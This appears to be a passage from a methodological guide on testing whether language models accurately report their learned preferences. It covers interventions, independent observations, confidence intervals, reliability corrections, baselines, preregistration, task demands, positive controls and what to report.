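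Parts shared by the choice and the report are also only limited evidence that the report describes how the choice was made. A stored preference for light could feed into the choice and, separately, into the report. "Light matters to me" would then be grounded in the preference. But "I compared the light first and then the rent" describes the process of choosing, and could still be an invention, like the account of carrying the 1.

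### What each intervention can establish

An experimenter should choose an intervention that fits the claim in the report. The table gives the strongest conclusion a positive result would support, assuming suitable controls.

| Intervention | What a positive result can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a new preference and ask about it | Training changed both the choices and the report | That the report depends on the preference |
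| Inject a concept and ask whether anything was injected | The report depends on an internal change | That the model knows what changed, or can report ordinary preferences |
| Add trials with a manipulated prompt | The model can tell an injection from unusual text | That it represents its own states as such |
| Restore or redirect components between the injection and the answer | The effect reaches the report through those components | That reports about ordinary choices use them too |
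| Switch on only the parts that matter for choosing | Choices and reports share parts of the model | That the report describes how the model combined the features |

The most direct test of the claim "I chose it for the light" would be to remove the learned preference for light. Suppose a model has learned weights of +80 for light, −40 for rent and +20 for floor area, and reports all three correctly. Researchers would find the parts of the model that make light affect its choices and switch them off. They would check with new choices that light no longer affects its decisions but rent and floor area still do, then ask for the weights again in a fresh context window.

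If the report is grounded, the reported weights should become roughly 0, −40 and +20. If the model relies on a stored description, it should still report +80 for light. If all three reported weights shrink, the researchers have probably damaged the model's ability to report. Switching off the same number of unrelated parts would show how much damage to expect. The test is possible only if the model stores its preference for light separately enough that researchers can remove it without removing the others. Atkinson and colleagues switched on and off the parts for a character's whole set of preferences, so they did not test whether one attribute can be separated from the others.

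## Choosing sample sizes, baselines and checks on a negative result

Suppose researchers switch off a model's preference for light, and its reported weight for light falls from +80 to +55. The report may have depended partly on the preference, or the number may vary that much between prompts. To tell which, the researchers need to know how precise their measurements are. They should also plan the analysis before they collect the data, because afterwards it is easy to find a reasonable-looking analysis that gives the result they hoped for.

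### Counting independent observations

Observations are independent if the error in one does not help to predict the error in another. Suppose a model chooses between two flats in 100 different pairs, sees each pair ten times, and picks the brighter flat in 60 per cent of its 1,000 answers. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of a sampling error, gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. But if the model answers each pair the same way all ten times, the repeats add no information, so the experiment has only 100 independent observations and the standard error is 4.9 points.

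Real benchmarks have this problem too. DROP is a reading test with several questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a standard error on DROP of 0.44 when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

What counts as one observation depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model prefers bright flats, each new pair of flats is an observation. If the claim is that the model can report preferences it has learned, each character with its own preferences is an observation, so ten more prompts about Macbeth do not increase the sample size. A claim about language models in general needs many models, preferably from different developers.

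Researchers can allow for some kinds of clustering and miss others. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open models on 192 questions about what a character believes, made up of 16 versions of each of 12 stories. Their regression let baseline accuracy vary by model family but not by story, so its intervals may be too narrow for a claim about new stories.

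### An interval for a correlation of 0.54

In the random-weight experiment, GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with its learned weights. The data consisted of 500 weights, but only 100 characters. To calculate a confidence interval, a researcher can use Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r into a number z whose standard error depends only on the number of observations, n:

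z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.54 / 0.46) = 0.604

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

With 100 independent observations, the standard error is 0.102. The 95 per cent interval for z is 0.604 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.405 to 0.803. Reversing the transformation gives an interval for r of 0.38 to 0.67. With 500 independent observations, the interval for r is 0.47 to 0.60.

Plunkett and colleagues report an interval of 0.47 to 0.62, close to the one for 500 observations. Their regression had no term for the character. They drew the target weights independently, but the errors in the reports may still be related because the model gives all five weights in one reply. If it confuses Macbeth with another character, all five can be wrong together. Treating the data as only 100 observations is probably too cautious, since five weights usually contain more information than one. The right interval is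 likely between those for 100 and 500 observations.

A cluster bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the correlation. A computer draws 100 characters at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all five weights for each character it draws. It recalculates the correlation, repeats the process several thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. A multilevel regression with a term for each character is another option. Neither method works well with only a handful of characters.

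The same arithmetic can be used to choose a sample size. If the true correlation is about 0.54, 200 independent observations give an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.63. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many observations.

Comparisons need fewer observations if both conditions use the same items. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 3 points on the same pairs of flats, and their scores on individual pairs correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 3 points, compared with 4.2 if the models had answered different pairs. In an example with this correlation and no sampling noise, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80 per cent of the time takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, detecting a 10-point difference takes 88.

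### How noise limits a correlation

A model could describe its preferences perfectly and still not score a correlation of 1, because researchers measure both the preferences and the reports with error. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that is not random error. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

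To estimate the reliability of the learned weights, researchers can split each character's choices into two halves, fit the regression to each half and correlate the two sets of weights. If that correlation is 0.82, the reliability of the full set is 2 × 0.82 / (1 + 0.82), or 0.90. They can do the same with two halves of the report prompts. If the reports from the two halves have a correlation of 0.67, the reliability of the full set of reports is 0.80.

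With these invented reliabilities, the highest expected correlation is √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.54 would correspond to a true one of 0.54 / 0.85, or about 0.64. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used this approach to compare models' answers with survey averages from different societies. Sampling noise in the surveys alone would have limited even a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.90.

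The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, simulated psychological experiments with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10 per cent were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. They also note that adding participants does not remove the downward bias caused by too few trials per person. Likewise, adding characters does not make up for too few choices from each.

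The reliabilities are estimates too. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives an example with an observed correlation of 0.6, two reliabilities of 0.5 and 100 people. The usual interval for the corrected correlation is 0.95 to 1, but allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities widens it to 0.84 to 1.

When a language model runs at temperature zero, repeating a prompt usually gives the same report, so reliability appears to be 1 even if slightly different wording would change the report. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability by splitting the data across different prompts. The correction formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, because anyone who relies on a single report from a model also gets the noise, which makes the uncorrected correlation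 more relevant to them.

### Baselines, excluded answers and temperature

A result above chance may still be unimpressive. If the brighter flat is the right answer in 70 of 100 pairs, naming the brighter flat every time scores 70. A model that scores 72 is well above the 50 expected by chance but barely above that baseline.

For a self-report, the untrained model is often a better baseline because its accuracy shows how well a model can guess from common sense alone. In the random-weight experiment, GPT-4o's baseline correlation was 0.10 (interval 0.02 to 0.19), so common sense may have contributed slightly.

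Excluding invalid answers can change a result as much as the choice of baseline does. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 reports are valid, and 60 of those are correct. Its accuracy is 75 per cent if the researchers drop the invalid reports and 60 per cent if they count them as wrong. It would be 80 per cent if every invalid report would have been correct in the proper format. Dropping invalid reports is especially risky if the model tends to refuse or break the format on difficult questions.

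Researchers also need a rule for wording prompts, such as writing several versions in advance, using all of them, and reporting the average and spread of the results. When another model grades the explanations, researchers should use more than one grader, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding questions does not reduce the error from differences in how graders treat particular systems.

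Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the researchers want to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, a slight preference for flat A looks the same as a firm one. In one of Miller's examples, a model that averages 67 per cent correct at temperature 1 scores 75 per cent at temperature zero.

Researchers can instead use the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, or ask each question several times and average the answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times rather than once reduces the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.5.

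### Picking the best of several prompts or layers

Suppose ten prompts all produce random guesses on 100 questions with two options. Each prompt has a 2.8 per cent chance of scoring 60 or more. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 25 per cent

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate that the best of ten such guessers scores 57.5 per cent on average. They argue that researchers who pick the best of several prompts should compare its score with that of the best of the same number of random guessers. They tried up to 200 sets of worked examples with each of six small models on 16 tasks. The best score beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those it did not beat this stronger baseline.

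The same thing happens when researchers train a probe on every layer and report the best one. If 40 probes guess independently on 100 trials, the best will score about 61 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the inflation is usually smaller. Researchers can measure it by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole search across layers and recording the best score each time. A simpler fix is to choose the prompt or layer on one set of trials and report its score on another.

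Choices about the analysis can produce even larger differences. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested for anchoring, in which a model's estimates move towards an arbitrary number it has been shown. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment with different models, prompts, questions and rules for extreme answers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could choose among these versions to claim that three different models showed consistent anchoring.

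Vaccaro recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For the experiment with flats, they would fix the exact prompts, the rule for invalid answers, the main measure and the threshold for success. They would also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot tests. The plan can include conditional steps, such as using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 per cent.

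Low costs strengthen the case for preregistering an experiment, because they make it easier for researchers to try many versions and leave some out of the paper. Vaccaro discusses the objection that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. But rerunning the published version does not reveal the versions left out. Researchers can still explore the data freely, as long as they label those results as exploratory and test them again on new data.

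### Why a failure may not show a missing ability

A negative result may mean only that the experiment was too small. Suppose the correlation between a model's reported and learned weights is 0.10 across 30 independent observations. The 95 per cent interval is −0.27 to 0.44, so the model may know its preferences fairly well or not at all. With the same correlation across 500 independent observations, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.19. If researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.20 was too small to matter, they could conclude that any self-knowledge measured by this test was negligible.

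A model may also fail because the test requires skills other than the one being measured. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. A young child may understand what another person believes but fail a test because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether something similar happens in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

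In one comparison, models either wrote an answer or chose between fixed options. One question said that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair cost $10 more than the coat. Either the model wrote the price of the coat, or the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and a tempting wrong answer, $3. In a second comparison, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability.

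The models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The relationship between the gap and model size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities Hu and Frank tested, but not for questions like the one about the coat. They tested only models that had no further training after pretraining, and they used one wording for each of the more demanding language tests.

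Later, *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent advantage for probabilities over direct questions, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a single verb could make one kind of question easier and another harder. In their stories, someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. The models did better on questions about absent owners when the text said the owner "thinks" the object is in a certain place, and better on questions about owners who watched the move when it said the owner "goes" to get it. A researcher who tested only one kind of story could mistake the verb's effect for the presence or absence of an ability.

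Less demanding tests also measure something slightly different. If a model cannot list five weights but gives a higher probability to "light" than to "rent" when asked which matters more, it may have some information about its preferences, but it has not shown that it can explain them.

Researchers have also disagreed about task demands in puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, once the stack had more than a few disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models were cutting very long answers short, not failing to reason. But *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40, and a limit on length cannot easily explain an error that early. Later researchers changed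 the design to separate the two explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the puzzle in stages, so that each answer was shorter, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks and allowed enough output for a full solution.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the experiment is working. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a negative result comes from the model or from the method.

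One kind of check tests the component skills separately, as Mayne and colleagues did when they checked whether models could calculate the distances needed for a minimal counterfactual. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) scored the meaning of an answer separately from its language. On one task, the models got the meaning right in 92.5 per cent of cases, but often failed the task because they did not answer properly in the required language, especially Chinese. A single score would have made this look like a failure to understand.

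Researchers can also plant a signal that the method should detect, as in the probe experiment that added the right answer to the hidden states. For self-reports, they can write the preferences into the prompt ("light +80, rent −40") and ask for the weights in the usual format. If the reports are still wrong, the model cannot handle the format, and its earlier failure is weak evidence about its self-knowledge. They can test the analysis by creating artificial reports with a true correlation of 0.3 and counting how often the analysis detects that correlation.

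Researchers can also check a negative result by trying better prompts or some training. If the random-weight experiment had stopped before the training on correct reports, it would have underestimated what GPT-4o could learn to do. But success after training does not prove that the model had the ability before, because training may have created it. Failure after training is stronger evidence of a limitation than failure without it, as with the GPT-3 models that still could not state most of their classification rules.

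Searching for a better prompt can also inflate the result, so researchers need to test the best prompt on new items and put the same effort into the baseline. If a well-controlled experiment gives a negative result, they can fairly conclude that this model, with these prompts and this amount of training, did not report its preferences with a correlation above 0.20.

### What to report

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version, which covers the model's identity and settings, the full prompts and whether any conversation carried over between requests. The table applies these points to the flats and adds the statistical ones.

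| Part of the experiment | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The hypothesis, the threshold for success and what counts as one observation |
| Model | The exact version, the means of access, the dates of use and any fine-tuning |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, whether the model reasoned first and the number of runs |
| Prompts | The full text, including system instructions, the order of the flats and whether each question had a fresh context window |
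| Other attempts | Every model, wording, layer and analysis tried, including those in pilot tests |
| Invalid answers | How many there were, the rule for handling them and the result if they count as wrong |
| Baselines | Scores for chance, the majority answer and the untrained model, with intervals |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for clustering, the reliabilities, and the correlation before and after correction |
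| Negative results | The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect and the results of the positive controls |
| Materials | The code, the items and every raw answer |

The raw answers matter because companies can withdraw or change a model without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends publishing these answers with the other materials, so that other researchers can check the analysis even if they can no longer run the model.
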